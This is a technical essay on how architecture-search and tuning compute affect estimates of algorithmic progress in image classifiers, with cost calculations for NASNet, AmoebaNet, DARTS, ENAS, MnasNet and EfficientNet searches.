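A narrow reading of the exclusion would leave out only networks whose own developers ran a search, such as EfficientNet. A broader one would also exclude models that use a searched network as their backbone, the main body of the model. Meta Pseudo Labels, a 2020 method in which one network labels images for another to learn from, reached its best ImageNet result with an EfficientNet backbone. The broadest reading would also exclude hand-designed networks trained with a searched augmentation policy, a set of rules for altering the training images. The six models that Erdil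 and Besiroglu name in their Shapley comparisons are all hand-designed, which fits any of these readings.

The stated reason for leaving out searched models is plausible but untested. A search that picks the best of many candidates at one size may find a design that does unusually well at that size but loses its advantage when enlarged. EfficientNet fits this explanation poorly, though, because Tan and Le chose its smallest version by search and then enlarged it by a rule, and they credit scaling for part of its success.

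Erdil and Besiroglu don't report what the doubling time would be with the searched models included. It would probably be shorter, because searched networks appeared late in the period and tended to reach high accuracy for their final-run compute, which raises the year coefficient. The change might be small, since EfficientNet-B0 fell almost exactly on the trend of Hernandez and Brown's hand-designed networks.

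Excluding searched models can't remove everything that searches contributed. If a designer copies a pattern from a searched network into a new network by hand, the new network is hand-designed, but its accuracy still comes partly from the search.

### Tuning and the year coefficient

Every model that stayed in the dataset needed some tuning. The regression has no term for tuning, so it could have omitted-variable bias. This bias occurs when a regression leaves out a cause that changes along with an included variable, and so attributes that cause's effect to the included variable.

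To see how this works, suppose that accuracy also depends on T, the compute used to tune each model. Let t be the number of years since 2012 and F the final-run compute. The full equation for effective compute is then:

C = α + a × t + b × ln F + c × ln T

The coefficient c is positive if more tuning improves accuracy. Now suppose that tuning compute depends on the date and on the size of the final run:

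ln T = k + g × t + h × ln F

Substituting this into the first equation gives what a regression without T would find:

C = (α + ck) + (a + cg) × t + (b + ch) × ln F

The estimated doubling time is therefore ln 2 × (b + ch) / (a + cg), while the doubling time with tuning held constant is ln 2 × b / a. The result is exact if tuning compute follows the second equation exactly, and approximate otherwise.

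If researchers tuned more each year for a given size of final run, g is positive. The year coefficient then includes the gain from the extra tuning, so the estimated doubling time is too short. Tuning could have increased in this way if researchers tuned mainly on small versions of their models and ran more of these trials as chips got cheaper.

But if every team ran, say, 20 full-size trials per model throughout the decade, tuning compute would rise in step with final-run compute. Then g = 0 and h = 1, and the bias goes the other way. If c were 0.02, then 0.02 of the compute coefficient of 0.154 would be due to tuning. The doubling time with tuning held constant would be 7.0 months, compared with 8.1 months from the published coefficients. The published compute coefficient would still be useful, because it describes what happens when a laboratory scales up its final runs and its tuning together.

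Researchers seldom report tuning compute, so g and h are unknown. A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be in the first case, where tuning grew over time independently of final-run compute. Suppose extra tuning alone doubled efficiency every 36 months. Doublings per month add up, so the rate for everything else is:

1/9 − 1/36 = 1/12

The 9-month doubling time becomes 12 months. Other assumptions about tuning give other answers:

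| Assumed doubling time from tuning alone | Gain from tuning over ten years | Doubling time without tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 72 months | 3-fold | 10.3 months |
| 36 months | 10-fold | 12 months |
| 24 months | 32-fold | 14.4 months |
| 18 months | 100-fold | 18 months |

The 36-month case requires tuning to have made training ten times as efficient over a decade. The 72-month case is easier to believe, because Hernandez and Brown often made training 2 to 4 times as efficient just by changing the learning-rate schedule. However, their accuracy target was low.

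These are gains from tuning, not growth in tuning compute. If ten times as much tuning were as useful as doubling final-run compute, a gain equal to one such doubling every 36 months would require tuning compute to grow tenfold over the same period.

The published interval of 4 to 25 months doesn't account for this bias, because every resample of the dataset lacks the same variable. Under the 36-month assumption, correcting for tuning would move the fast end only from 3.6 to 3.9 months, but the slow end from 25 to 86. If progress was near the slow end of the interval, most of it could have come from tuning.

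Commenters on the forum version of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* had a related dispute. One took the result to mean that pausing very large training runs would do little to slow algorithmic progress, since that progress comes from many small runs. Another replied that compute causes algorithmic progress, and that the compute of a single run is only "a lower bound on the total compute spent". The first answered that small experiments could continue during such a pause. Both accepted that experiments use compute, but they disagreed about whether large experiments are necessary. The regression can't settle that because it has no data on experiments of any size.

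The same difficulty affects estimates for language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient in ten years, which works out to a doubling every 8.3 months. According to the paper, it is still unclear which changes produced such gains and whether the gains hold at every scale. A year coefficient can't clarify this because it combines all the improvements over time that weren't measured separately.

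### Searched models in Epoch AI's database

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated compute by following a guide from Sevilla and others, who had used the same approach in a broader study. That study, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), collected compute figures for 123 notable machine-learning systems and found that training compute doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2022. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that developers often train a system several times to choose hyperparameters but seldom report doing so, and they state that their dataset records only the final training run.

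At least one entry breaks the rule of counting only the final training run. Epoch AI's database, which grew out of that dataset, lists 2.2 × 10²¹ operations and 800 GPUs for NASv3, a network from Zoph and Le's 2016 search. That operation count falls between OpenAI's two estimates for the entire search, so it must include all the candidates. A single candidate took 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Even if the final network took ten times as many, the entry would be roughly 1,500 times too high.

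The 2022 study probably used a similar figure. Sevilla and colleagues divided systems from 2016 onwards into a regular-scale group and a large-scale group, and listed NASv3 among those that could reasonably go in either. The regular-scale trend starts at about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations in 2016. A single candidate from the search would use one-twentieth of that, far below the boundary with the large-scale group.

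One entry has little effect on a trend fitted to dozens of systems. Suppose NASv3 was one of the 60 regular-scale systems and their dates were spread evenly from 2016 to early 2022. Counting one candidate's compute instead of the whole search's would then shorten that group's doubling time from 5.9 months to about 5.5, which is well within the study's uncertainty.

The entry matters more when a comparison starts from it. Epoch AI reports that the number of processors used in training grew by a factor of more than 20 between NASv3 in 2016 and Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta trained on 16,384 GPUs in 2024. But Zoph and Le used their 800 GPUs for NASv3 to train 800 separate networks at a time, while Meta used all of its GPUs to train one. The same table lists 32 processors for PixelCNN, an image generator from June 2016, and a comparison starting there would show an increase of about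 500-fold.

For other searched systems, what a compute figure should include depends on how the search produced the final weights. AmoebaNet-A, PNASNet-5, MnasNet and ProxylessNAS are fairly simple cases because their developers chose a design by search and then trained it separately. The final-run rule therefore counts only the final training run.

Once-for-All is harder to classify. It trains one large network and then extracts smaller ones from it for different devices, so training the large network both prepares for the search and produces the final weights. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its compute figures, includes the training of any "pretrained base models used as components" in a model's total. By that rule, each extracted network's total should include all the compute used to train the large one, even if hundreds of others were extracted from it.

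The documentation for Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* has no rule for search or tuning compute. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, has its own column in the database, and search compute could have one too. Each record is labeled by uncertainty, from "Confident" (within a factor of 3) to "Speculative" (within a factor of 30). Readers can't tell from these labels that the figure for an entry like NASv3 is for search, because it is quite accurate as an estimate of the search's compute.

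The database also contains notes on how Epoch AI estimated each figure, and a rough calculation can show when those notes need a closer look. A small network that uses 0.4 billion multiply-adds per image and trains on ImageNet for 300 epochs needs:

0.4 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 300 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁷ operations

If the recorded figure for such a network is hundreds of times higher, it almost certainly includes the search. If it is only two or three times higher, the difference could come from either a search that used little compute or a wrong guess about utilisation.

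## What NASNet and later architecture searches cost, and how much was needed

In 2016, an architecture search for image classifiers took more than 20,000 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). By 2018, researchers had reported searches that found better networks in under ten GPU-days. An estimate that includes search compute therefore has to specify whether it counts the compute a search actually used or the compute a more efficient method would have needed, since the two can differ several hundredfold.

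Surveys disagree about how long Zoph and Le's 2016 search ran on its 800 GPUs. *Neural Architecture Search: Insights from 1000 Papers* gives two weeks, Elsken and colleagues give three to four, and *AutoML* (2019) gives 28 days on Nvidia K40 chips. The 28-day figure is the most credible because it also appears in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), a follow-up that Zoph and Le wrote with colleagues. Running 800 GPUs for 28 days takes 22,400 GPU-days. A footnote in the follow-up mislabels this number as GPU-hours, so anyone who copies it understates the search's compute 24-fold.

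### How NASNet's search worked

The follow-up produced NASNet, a family of networks for ImageNet. Zoph and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as a proxy task and searched for small building blocks, called cells, that they could reuse in larger networks. They needed a normal cell, which keeps the image the same size, and a reduction cell, which halves its height and width.

Each cell consists of five blocks. For every block, the controller (a small recurrent network) makes five choices:

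1. a first input, which can be the output of either of the two previous cells or of an earlier block in the same cell
2. a second input, from the same options
3. an operation for the first input, from a list of 13 that includes several convolutions and kinds of pooling
4. an operation for the second input, from the same list
5. a way to combine the two results, either adding them or stacking them side by side.

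Each candidate has two cells of five blocks, and each block requires five choices, for a total of 50. Each cell forms its output by concatenating the block outputs that no other block uses.

To score a candidate, the search program built a small network from copies of the two cells, trained it for 20 epochs on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured its accuracy on another 5,000. After every 20 candidates, it adjusted the controller to make the choices that had produced more accurate networks more likely. It stopped after 20,000 candidates. Zoph and colleagues then trained the top 250 to convergence and chose the best one.

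The retraining mattered a lot. *Progressive Neural Architecture Search* (Liu, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) reports that the cell that became NASNet-A, the best of the family, ranked only 70th among the 250 before retraining. Twenty epochs on CIFAR-10 were enough to find a promising group of cells but not to pick the best one.

For ImageNet, Zoph and colleagues reused the cell designs but trained the weights from scratch. They stacked more copies of the cells and added extra reduction cells because the images were 299 or 331 pixels wide instead of 32. They chose the number of cells and filters by hand, which let them make small and large versions from one search.

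The NASNet search ran on 500 P100 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. Other papers give lower figures. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) reports 450 GPUs for three to four days, and a table in *SNAS* (2018), a paper on a later search method, lists 1,800 GPU-days.

Going from 22,400 GPU-days to 2,000 looks like an 11-fold saving, but the P100 is a faster chip than the K40. At a peak of about 9.3 × 10¹² operations per second and the 33% utilisation that OpenAI assumed for the 2016 search, NASNet's search comes to:

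500 GPUs × 9.3 × 10¹² × 33% × 4 days ≈ 5.3 × 10²⁰ operations

That is about 1,100 times AlexNet's training compute and a fifth of the 2.7 × 10²¹ operations estimated by the same method for the 2016 search. Zoph and colleagues reported a roughly sevenfold reduction.

Most of NASNet's saving over the 2016 search probably came from training smaller networks, which searching for a cell made possible. Little of it came from doing less training. The 2016 search processed about 29 billion images, counting repeats, and NASNet's processed at least 21 billion.

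### What NASNet and AmoebaNet gained

The 2016 search produced a network with 3.65% error on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than the best hand-designed network, DenseNet, which had 3.46% error and about two-thirds as many weights. NASNet did much better than the 2016 search, and on ImageNet it matched or beat hand-designed networks at every size its developers tried.

| Network | Designed by | Multiply-adds per image (billions) | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
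|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | hand | 0.57 | 70.6% |
| ShuffleNet | hand | 0.52 | 70.9% |
| NASNet-A, small | search | 0.56 | 74.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | hand | 13.2 | 80.1% |
| NASNet-A, medium | search | 4.9 | 80.8% |
| DPN-131 | hand | 32.0 | 81.5% |
| SENet | hand | 42.3 | 82.7% |
| NASNet-A, large | search | 23.8 | 82.7% |
| AmoebaNet-A | search | 23.1 | 82.8% |

The large NASNet-A needed 44% less arithmetic per image than SENet for the same accuracy. That is enough to estimate a break-even number, if both networks train for the same number of epochs. Assuming 100 epochs, each training run saves:

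(42.3 − 23.8) × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.28 × 10⁶ × 100 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

At this saving per run, it takes about 37 training runs to recover the search's 5.3 × 10²⁰ operations. The medium version needs about 83 runs when compared with Inception-ResNet v2. These are small numbers for designs that anyone could reuse, although they count the compute used to design SENet and Inception-ResNet as zero. At the small size, the search improved accuracy by three percentage points for about the same arithmetic, so there is no compute saving from which to calculate a number of runs.

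AmoebaNet came from the same search space as NASNet, but *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the controller with an evolutionary method. The method keeps a population of 100 trained networks. At each step it draws 25 at random, copies the most accurate, changes one connection or operation in the copy, trains it and discards the oldest network in the population. Real and colleagues suggest that discarding the oldest network, rather than the worst, stops a design from surviving on one lucky training run, because it can last only if its copies also score well.

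Each search trained 20,000 networks for 25 epochs on CIFAR-10, using 450 K40s for about seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. NASNet's search took only 2,000 GPU-days, but its GPUs were more than twice as fast. At the same assumed utilisation, each of these searches used about 3.8 × 10²⁰ operations, fewer than NASNet's. Comparisons of search methods usually list GPU-days without converting them to operations, which makes NASNet's search appear to have used less compute.

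AmoebaNet-A reached 82.8% with 23.1 billion multiply-adds, only 3% fewer than NASNet-A. Under the same assumptions as before, AmoebaNet-A would have to be trained about 700 times in place of NASNet-A to save as much compute as its search used, compared with 37 times for NASNet in place of SENet. The two searches used similar amounts of compute, but the AmoebaNet search had a much better network to improve on. Real and colleagues also enlarged AmoebaNet-A to 104 billion multiply-adds and got 83.9%, a record at the time, but that gain came from using more compute in the final training run.

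### How later methods cut the cost

The NASNet and AmoebaNet searches trained every candidate architecture separately and then threw its weights away. Three methods published in 2017 and 2018 avoided much of this training.

Progressive NAS trains fewer candidates. It first trains all 136 distinct one-block cells and fits a small predictor that estimates a cell's accuracy from its description. It then adds a second block to each cell in every possible way, ranks the results with the predictor, and trains only the top 256. Repeating this until the cells have five blocks brings the total to 136 + 4 × 256 = 1,160 trained networks.

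In a test on the same search space, the reinforcement-learning method needed 5,808 networks to match the accuracy of the best one that Progressive NAS found, or five times as many. Liu and colleagues report that the saving in total compute was about eightfold, because the older method also retrains its best 250 candidates:

(5,808 × 0.9 million + 250 × 13.5 million) / (1,160 × 0.9 million) ≈ 8.2

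A network processes 0.9 million images in 20 epochs and 13.5 million in 300. The saving was 21-fold compared with the published NASNet search, which trained 20,000 candidates, but the search spaces differed.

ENAS, the method of Pham and colleagues, treats every candidate architecture as a path through one large network, so candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its weights. The method alternates between two phases. In the first, it makes a pass through the training images, updating the shared weights along paths that the controller generates. In the second, it holds the weights fixed and trains the controller, scoring each path on a small batch of validation images. Only the final candidate, the best of a few samples, is trained from scratch. The search took less than 16 hours on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

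DARTS (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) replaces the controller with gradient descent, the method that already trains the weights. Suppose a connection in the cell could be either a convolution or a pooling operation. DARTS computes both and adds their outputs in proportions it can adjust, such as 0.6 and 0.4. As *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) explains, the search alternates between updating the network's weights on training images and updating the proportions on validation images. At the end, DARTS keeps the operation with the largest proportion at each connection. Keeping every option active takes a lot of memory, so the search uses a network of 8 cells, while the final network has 20.

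The table compares the methods in GPU-days. Its two CIFAR-10 error columns are for training without and with cutout, which hides a random square of each training image.

| Search | Chip | GPU-days | Candidates trained separately | Error without cutout | Error with cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, 2016 | K40 | 22,400 | 12,800 | 3.65% | – |
| NASNet-A | P100 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 3.41% | 2.65% |
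| AmoebaNet-A | K40 | 3,150 | 20,000 | 3.34% | – |
| Progressive NAS | P100 (estimate) | 95 to 240 | 1,160 | 3.41% | – |
| ENAS | GTX 1080 Ti | under 0.7 | none | – | 2.89% |
| DARTS, rerun | P100 | 10 | 4 finalists | – | 2.78% |

Liu and colleagues report images processed rather than GPU time, so the range for Progressive NAS is NASNet's 2,000 GPU-days divided by 21 and by 8.2. The later searches also found much smaller networks, with 3 to 5 million weights compared with 37 million in the 2016 network. Cutout lowered NASNet-A's error by 0.76 percentage points, more than the difference between any two searches within either column.

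The DARTS row is a rerun by Li and Talwalkar in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*. The published total was 5 GPU-days. It covers four searches, because the result depends on the random starting point, and a short training run for each winner to choose among them. Li and Talwalkar found that the ranking of the winners changed between 100 and 600 epochs, so they used 600, which doubled the total. The ENAS figure has a similar problem because it covers only one search. When the developers of DARTS reran ENAS, they used 6 GPU-days to reach 2.91%.

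### Comparisons with random choices

A low error doesn't show that a search was useful, because other networks in the same space might do just as well. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes two simple controls. Random sampling draws one design and returns it untested, so it uses no search compute and measures how good the space is. Random search draws many designs, tests them and keeps the best. It can use as much compute as a more elaborate strategy, and comparing the two at equal compute measures how much that strategy adds.

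Li and Talwalkar tested random search in the space that DARTS uses. One version trained more than 700 random designs for one epoch each, then repeatedly kept the best quarter and trained them four times as long, up to 300 epochs. It used 9 GPU-days and reached an average error of 3.03%, against 2.78% for DARTS. Their other version kept the shared weights but replaced the controller with random draws. It used 9.7 GPU-days and reached 2.85%, although the average over six repeats was 2.92%. DARTS was better by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. Scoring candidates with little compute seems to matter more than the method of proposing them.

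In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) ran four search methods ten times each with different random seeds, drew ten random designs from the same space, and trained all the resulting designs for 600 epochs on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| NAO | 96.86% | 97.10% |
| ENAS | 96.76% | 96.95% |
| DARTS | 96.62% | 96.80% |
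| Random sampling | 96.48% | 96.74% |
| BayesNAS | 95.99% | 96.41% |

In image classification, ENAS and NAO did better than random sampling, with p-values of 0.01 or less in Yu and colleagues' own significance tests. NAO's advantage of 0.38 points is small, removing about a tenth of the errors. Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the searches perform about as well as random sampling is therefore a little too harsh for this task.

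They also found a likely reason the searches gained so little. In a smaller search space where they could look up each design's true accuracy, they compared the ranking under shared weights with the ranking after separate training. The correlation was only about 0.2 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). When they trained candidates separately, the search methods beat random sampling by a clear margin. Sharing weights cut the compute needed for searching by a factor of roughly a thousand, but it also removed much of the information that a search depends on.

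The broadest test is by Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*. They applied eight methods with search times under 4 GPU-days to each of five image datasets. For each combination of method and dataset, they compared eight searched networks with eight random ones from the same search space, trained in the same way. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the searched networks were worse on average. The largest relative gain was 2.9%, and on CIFAR-10 none exceeded 0.8%.

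Yang and colleagues then trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space. Their accuracy averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. NASNet-A, the result of a 2,000-GPU-day search, reached 97.35% (2.65% error), about a third of a percentage point above the average random network from this later space. Switching from a plain training recipe to one with every common trick made a much larger difference, raising the accuracy of random networks by more than 3 percentage points.

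These tests cover fast methods in narrow search spaces, mostly a single one. The results don't carry over directly to NASNet and AmoebaNet, which trained their candidates separately. Zoph and colleagues ran a random search with the same number of candidates, and after 20 epochs its best network was more than 1 percentage point less accurate than the controller's. Real and colleagues found that evolution and reinforcement learning beat random search. In a different space, where the networks' accuracies were already known, *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that random search over 2,000 networks averaged 93.66% accuracy, while the best network in the space reached 94.18%.

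The controls also measured accuracy, but an efficiency estimate depends on the compute needed to reach a given accuracy. A search could find a network that is no more accurate than a random one but takes less arithmetic to train. Real and colleagues found a similar difference between search methods, with evolved networks matching the accuracy of those found by reinforcement learning while using fewer operations.

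### What the published costs leave out

The compute reported for an architecture search usually covers one successful run. Zoph and colleagues say NASNet-A, NASNet-B and NASNet-C came from their best three searches, so they ran at least three, in slightly different search spaces. If each used 2,000 GPU-days, the total was at least 6,000, and the break-even number against SENet rises from 37 to about 110. They also ran smaller experiments to choose a search space, but they don't report how much compute those used.

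AmoebaNet's accounts are more detailed. Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each at full scale, and 15 searches at 3,150 GPU-days come to 47,250. By the same hardware method as before, that is about twice the compute of the 2016 search. Before that, they tried five settings for evolution and eight for reinforcement learning, which would add up to 40,950 GPU-days if those trials were also full-size. Only the five evolution runs could have produced AmoebaNet-A, since it was the best network among them. Three figures are therefore defensible:

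- 3,150 GPU-days for one search
- 15,750 for the five searches that AmoebaNet-A was the best of
- 47,250 or more for the whole study.

Tables of search compute use the lowest figure for AmoebaNet-A, 3,150 GPU-days. Li and Talwalkar's table even gives this figure for AmoebaNet-B, a different network from a larger search. That search used 2.5 times as much training as the one for AmoebaNet-A, by Liu and colleagues' count of images processed.

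Progressive NAS has the largest gap between reported search compute and the compute used in development. Its reported search processed 1.0 billion images. To compare different kinds of predictor, Liu and colleagues also trained about 40,000 random cells for 20 epochs each, which meant processing 36 billion images, more than the whole NASNet search. Someone who uses the finished method doesn't need to repeat this work, but it was part of developing a method whose main advantage is that it needs little compute.

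The cost reported for the random-search control also leaves out earlier tuning. Li and Talwalkar tried five settings of their shared-weights version, with four trials of each, and report 9.7 GPU-days for the last setting. Choosing among the trials took 6 GPU-days per setting, or about 30 in total. They estimate that the experiments in their paper cost tens of thousands of dollars. Yang and colleagues tested eight methods and found no reported figure for the time spent tuning any of the methods themselves.

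None of these figures include the human work of designing the search space. Zoph and colleagues chose their 13 operations because they were common in published hand-designed networks, and they fixed the overall layout of stacked cells by hand. Liu and colleagues then dropped five of the operations and one way of combining results because the NASNet search had never used them. Progressive NAS therefore relied on findings from a search that took 2,000 GPU-days, and its total of 1.0 billion images doesn't include any share of that compute.

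Yang and colleagues tried to measure how much these choices matter. They replaced the operations in the DARTS space with a deliberately poor set, including plain convolutions as large as 11 × 11, and trained 56 random networks. Average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Changing the number of cells, which researchers pick by hand, had a larger effect than changing the cell. If that holds more generally, much of the credit for a searched network belongs to the people who designed its layout and training recipe, whose time and trial runs nobody recorded.

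A search can use far more compute than the minimum needed to find an equally good network, and the published figure may be far from both. For a historical account of the resources behind NASNet, the relevant amount is at least 6,000 GPU-days. For someone deciding how to get a similar network in 2018, it was about 10 GPU-days, given everything earlier searches had established.

### Cheaper search as algorithmic progress

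NASNet's search used 2,000 P100 GPU-days in 2017. The rerun of DARTS, a method published 11 months after NASNet, used 10 P100 GPU-days, a 200-fold reduction. It found a network with the same number of weights as NASNet's and nearly the same error (2.78%, against NASNet's 2.65%). By comparison, final-run efficiency improved 44-fold over seven years by Hernandez and Brown's measure.

A measure based on final runs would not capture any of this improvement. The two finished networks are about the same size, so DARTS would appear to be a very slight step backwards. But better search methods are algorithmic progress in the ordinary sense, since they get a similar result with much less compute.

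The 200-fold figure is a one-off jump between two methods, so it shouldn't be extrapolated. It also depends on the starting point. The improvement looks much less impressive when measured against random sampling, which takes no search compute, because part of it came from researchers learning to build search spaces in which almost any design works.

The accounting problem is also smaller for later networks because search came to need less compute. Ten P100 GPU-days at 33% utilisation come to about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or six AlexNet training runs. Training the large NASNet-A once instead of SENet would save at least as much compute as a search of that size uses.

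### Searches run by language models

Several searches from 2025 and 2026 use a language model to propose designs, often by writing or editing the network's code. Their reported compute for small-image datasets is mostly between one and thirty GPU-days, so they haven't continued the steep fall of 2017 and 2018. It varies mainly with how long each candidate trains.

At the low end of search compute, Gu, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Iterative LLM-Based NAS with Feedback Memory*, ran 2,000 rounds of proposing and testing in about 18 hours (0.75 GPU-days, or 32 seconds per round) on one RTX 4090, a consumer card that also ran the language model. Each candidate trained for only one epoch on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy after that epoch was 71.5%, which isn't comparable with the 97% of fully trained networks, and the NASNet search had already shown that rankings can be unreliable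 even after 20 epochs.

*Structuring Open-Ended NAS* (2026) is closer to the older approach of training candidates properly. Evaluating 500 new designs took 24 A100 GPU-days on CIFAR-10, or about 70 minutes per design, and 30 GPU-days on a reduced version of ImageNet. *LM-Searcher* (2025) takes a middle course, training 500 candidates for 10 epochs each and retraining the best five for 200 each. The total is 6,000 epochs, compared with 475,000 for NASNet's search.

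The GPU time for *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* can be worked out from the reported dollar costs. Excluding the language model, the main runs cost $768 on machines with eight RTX 2080 Ti cards, at $0.649 an hour per machine. That comes to about 1,180 machine-hours, or 390 GPU-days, an average of 23 GPU-days for each of the 17 tasks.

A search can use little compute without a language model. *CARL* (2025) ranks designs with a trained predictor and reports using 0.25 GPU-days. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a review, still describes random search as often matching or beating more structured methods on a fixed budget.

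These newer searches also rely on earlier work that their compute figures leave out. *Structuring Open-Ended NAS* takes its design ideas from papers presented at a 2023 computer vision conference. This automates part of choosing a search space but still depends on the experiments behind those papers. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) starts its main searches from ResNet-32, a hand-designed network. Some tests of *CARL* and *LM-Searcher* look up accuracies in a public table of 15,625 networks that other researchers had already trained, so a search there can appear to need almost no compute. The GPU-day figures also exclude the compute used to train the language models, which is far larger than the compute used in any of these searches, though those models also have many other uses.

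## Setting EfficientNet's search cost against its savings

The search behind EfficientNet-B0 probably used about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, as much compute as 170 AlexNet training runs. Assigning all of it to one EfficientNet-B0 run would turn a 44-fold efficiency gain over AlexNet into a 170-fold loss. The savings offset the search compute after about 170 runs if the alternative is AlexNet, but only after about 9,000 if the alternative is ShuffleNet v2, the most efficient hand-designed network that Hernandez and Brown measured. The search estimate is based on an earlier, related search because Tan and Le don't report the compute used for theirs.

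### How MnasNet's search worked

The earlier search produced MnasNet, a family of image classifiers for phones. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MnasNet*, wanted networks that were both accurate and fast, so they scored each candidate with a formula that combined the two:

reward = accuracy × (latency / 75 ms)^(−0.07)

Latency is the time a phone takes to classify one image, and the target was 75 milliseconds. Tan, Chen and colleagues chose the exponent, −0.07, because they had noticed that doubling a network's latency usually raised its accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, for example from 70% to 73.5%. Since 2^(−0.07) is about 0.95, a candidate that is twice as slow needs about that much extra accuracy to earn the same reward.

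The search used the same kind of controller as NASNet, but it trained each candidate for 5 epochs on ImageNet, tested it on 50,000 held-out images and timed it on a Pixel phone. After testing about 8,000 candidates, Tan, Chen and colleagues trained the best 15 in full and published three that balance speed and accuracy differently.

MnasNet didn't use CIFAR-10 as a proxy task because networks found on small images have to be enlarged for ImageNet, which changes their latency. It also dropped NASNet's approach of repeating the same cell throughout the network. In its search space, each block of layers has its own convolution type, filter size and number of layers, which allows about 10¹³ designs. Many of the options are small changes to MobileNet v2, a hand-designed phone network, so the search started from a good design.

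Each search took 4.5 days on 64 of Google's TPUv2 devices. The smallest of the three published networks, MnasNet-A1, reached 75.2% top-1 accuracy with a latency of 78 milliseconds. MobileNet v2 reached 72.0% at 75 milliseconds, and an enlarged version reached 74.7% at 143 milliseconds.

### From MnasNet to EfficientNet

For EfficientNet, Tan and Le kept MnasNet's search space and exponent but replaced latency with operations per image, because they weren't designing for a particular device. They set a target of 0.4 billion multiply-adds, and the search returned EfficientNet-B0, which uses 0.39 billion. In announcing the result, they said they had used the same search framework as MnasNet.

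If EfficientNet's search also used 5-epoch training runs, it favoured designs that learn quickly early in training, which could help explain why EfficientNet-B0 reaches AlexNet's accuracy in only 4 epochs.

The larger EfficientNets, B1 to B7, didn't need searches of their own. Tan and Le enlarged B0 with a rule they call compound scaling, which increases three dimensions together:

depth × 1.2^φ, width × 1.1^φ, image size × 1.15^φ

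Depth is the number of layers, width is the number of channels in each layer, and φ sets how much larger the network becomes. The number of operations grows in proportion to depth, to the square of width and to the square of image size. Raising φ by 1 therefore multiplies the number of operations by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.9.

Tan and Le chose the three scaling coefficients by a small grid search on networks about twice the size of B0, then reused them for every larger model. Searching 8,000 candidates at B7's size, with 37 billion multiply-adds per image, would have taken about 1.1 × 10²² operations, more than 100 times as many as the search for B0.

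The EfficientNet paper doesn't report how many combinations the grid search covered or how long each one trained. These details could matter because training a network twice the size of B0 for 350 epochs, EfficientNet's usual schedule, takes 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations. About 42 such runs would use as much compute as the architecture search. If each run lasted only 5 epochs, the grid search would use a negligible amount of compute.

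### Two estimates of the search's compute

MnasNet's search can stand in for EfficientNet's because the two were so similar. *Efficient Differentiable Neural Architecture Search with Meta Kernels* (2019) makes the same substitution for MobileNet v3 and MixNet, two other networks from the same framework. At 0.3 billion multiply-adds per image, about the size of MnasNet-A1, the operation count is:

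8,000 candidates × 5 epochs × 1.23 × 10⁶ images × 0.3 × 10⁹ multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 9 × 10¹⁹ operations

If EfficientNet's candidates averaged 0.4 billion multiply-adds instead, the total would be about 1.2 × 10²⁰. Training 15 finalists for 350 epochs each would add roughly 10¹⁹.

The estimate from hardware time is much higher. A TPUv2 chip has a peak speed of about 45 × 10¹² operations per second. Tan, Chen and colleagues don't say whether a "device" is one chip or a board of four, which is how Google rented them out. At 33% utilisation, the two readings give:

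64 × 45 × 10¹² × 33% × 4.5 days ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁰ operations

64 × 180 × 10¹² × 33% × 4.5 days ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ operations

These figures are 4 and 17 times the operation count, most likely because the chips ran far below 33% utilisation. Doing 9 × 10¹⁹ operations in the available time would have required only 8% utilisation with one chip per device, or 2% with four.

Such low utilisation is plausible because these networks save arithmetic with depthwise convolutions, which process each channel separately. These convolutions take few operations but still read and write a lot of memory, so the chip is idle much of the time. Radosavovic and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, trained EfficientNet-B0 for 100 epochs in 11.7 hours on eight GPUs. ResNet-50 took 12.2 hours on the same number of GPUs, although it does ten times as much arithmetic per image.

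In *EfficientNetV2*, Tan and Le (2021) found the same problem in EfficientNet-B4. Replacing the depthwise convolutions in its early layers with ordinary ones increased the number of operations by two-thirds but made the network train 38% faster on TPUs.

The search probably added delays too. TPU software has to compile each new network before training it, and the controller may have had to wait for the slowest candidate in a batch.

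Two groups outside the project estimated how long MnasNet's search would take on GPUs. Cai, Zhu and Han (2018), in *ProxylessNAS*, estimated about 40,000 V100 GPU-hours. Wu and colleagues (2018), in *FBNet*, measured 17 minutes per epoch on eight GPUs, or about 91,000 GPU-hours for the full search. Both figures cover the same 40,000 epochs, so the difference comes from hardware and software. At the V100's peak of 15.7 × 10¹² operations per second, Cai and colleagues' figure implies about 4% utilisation.

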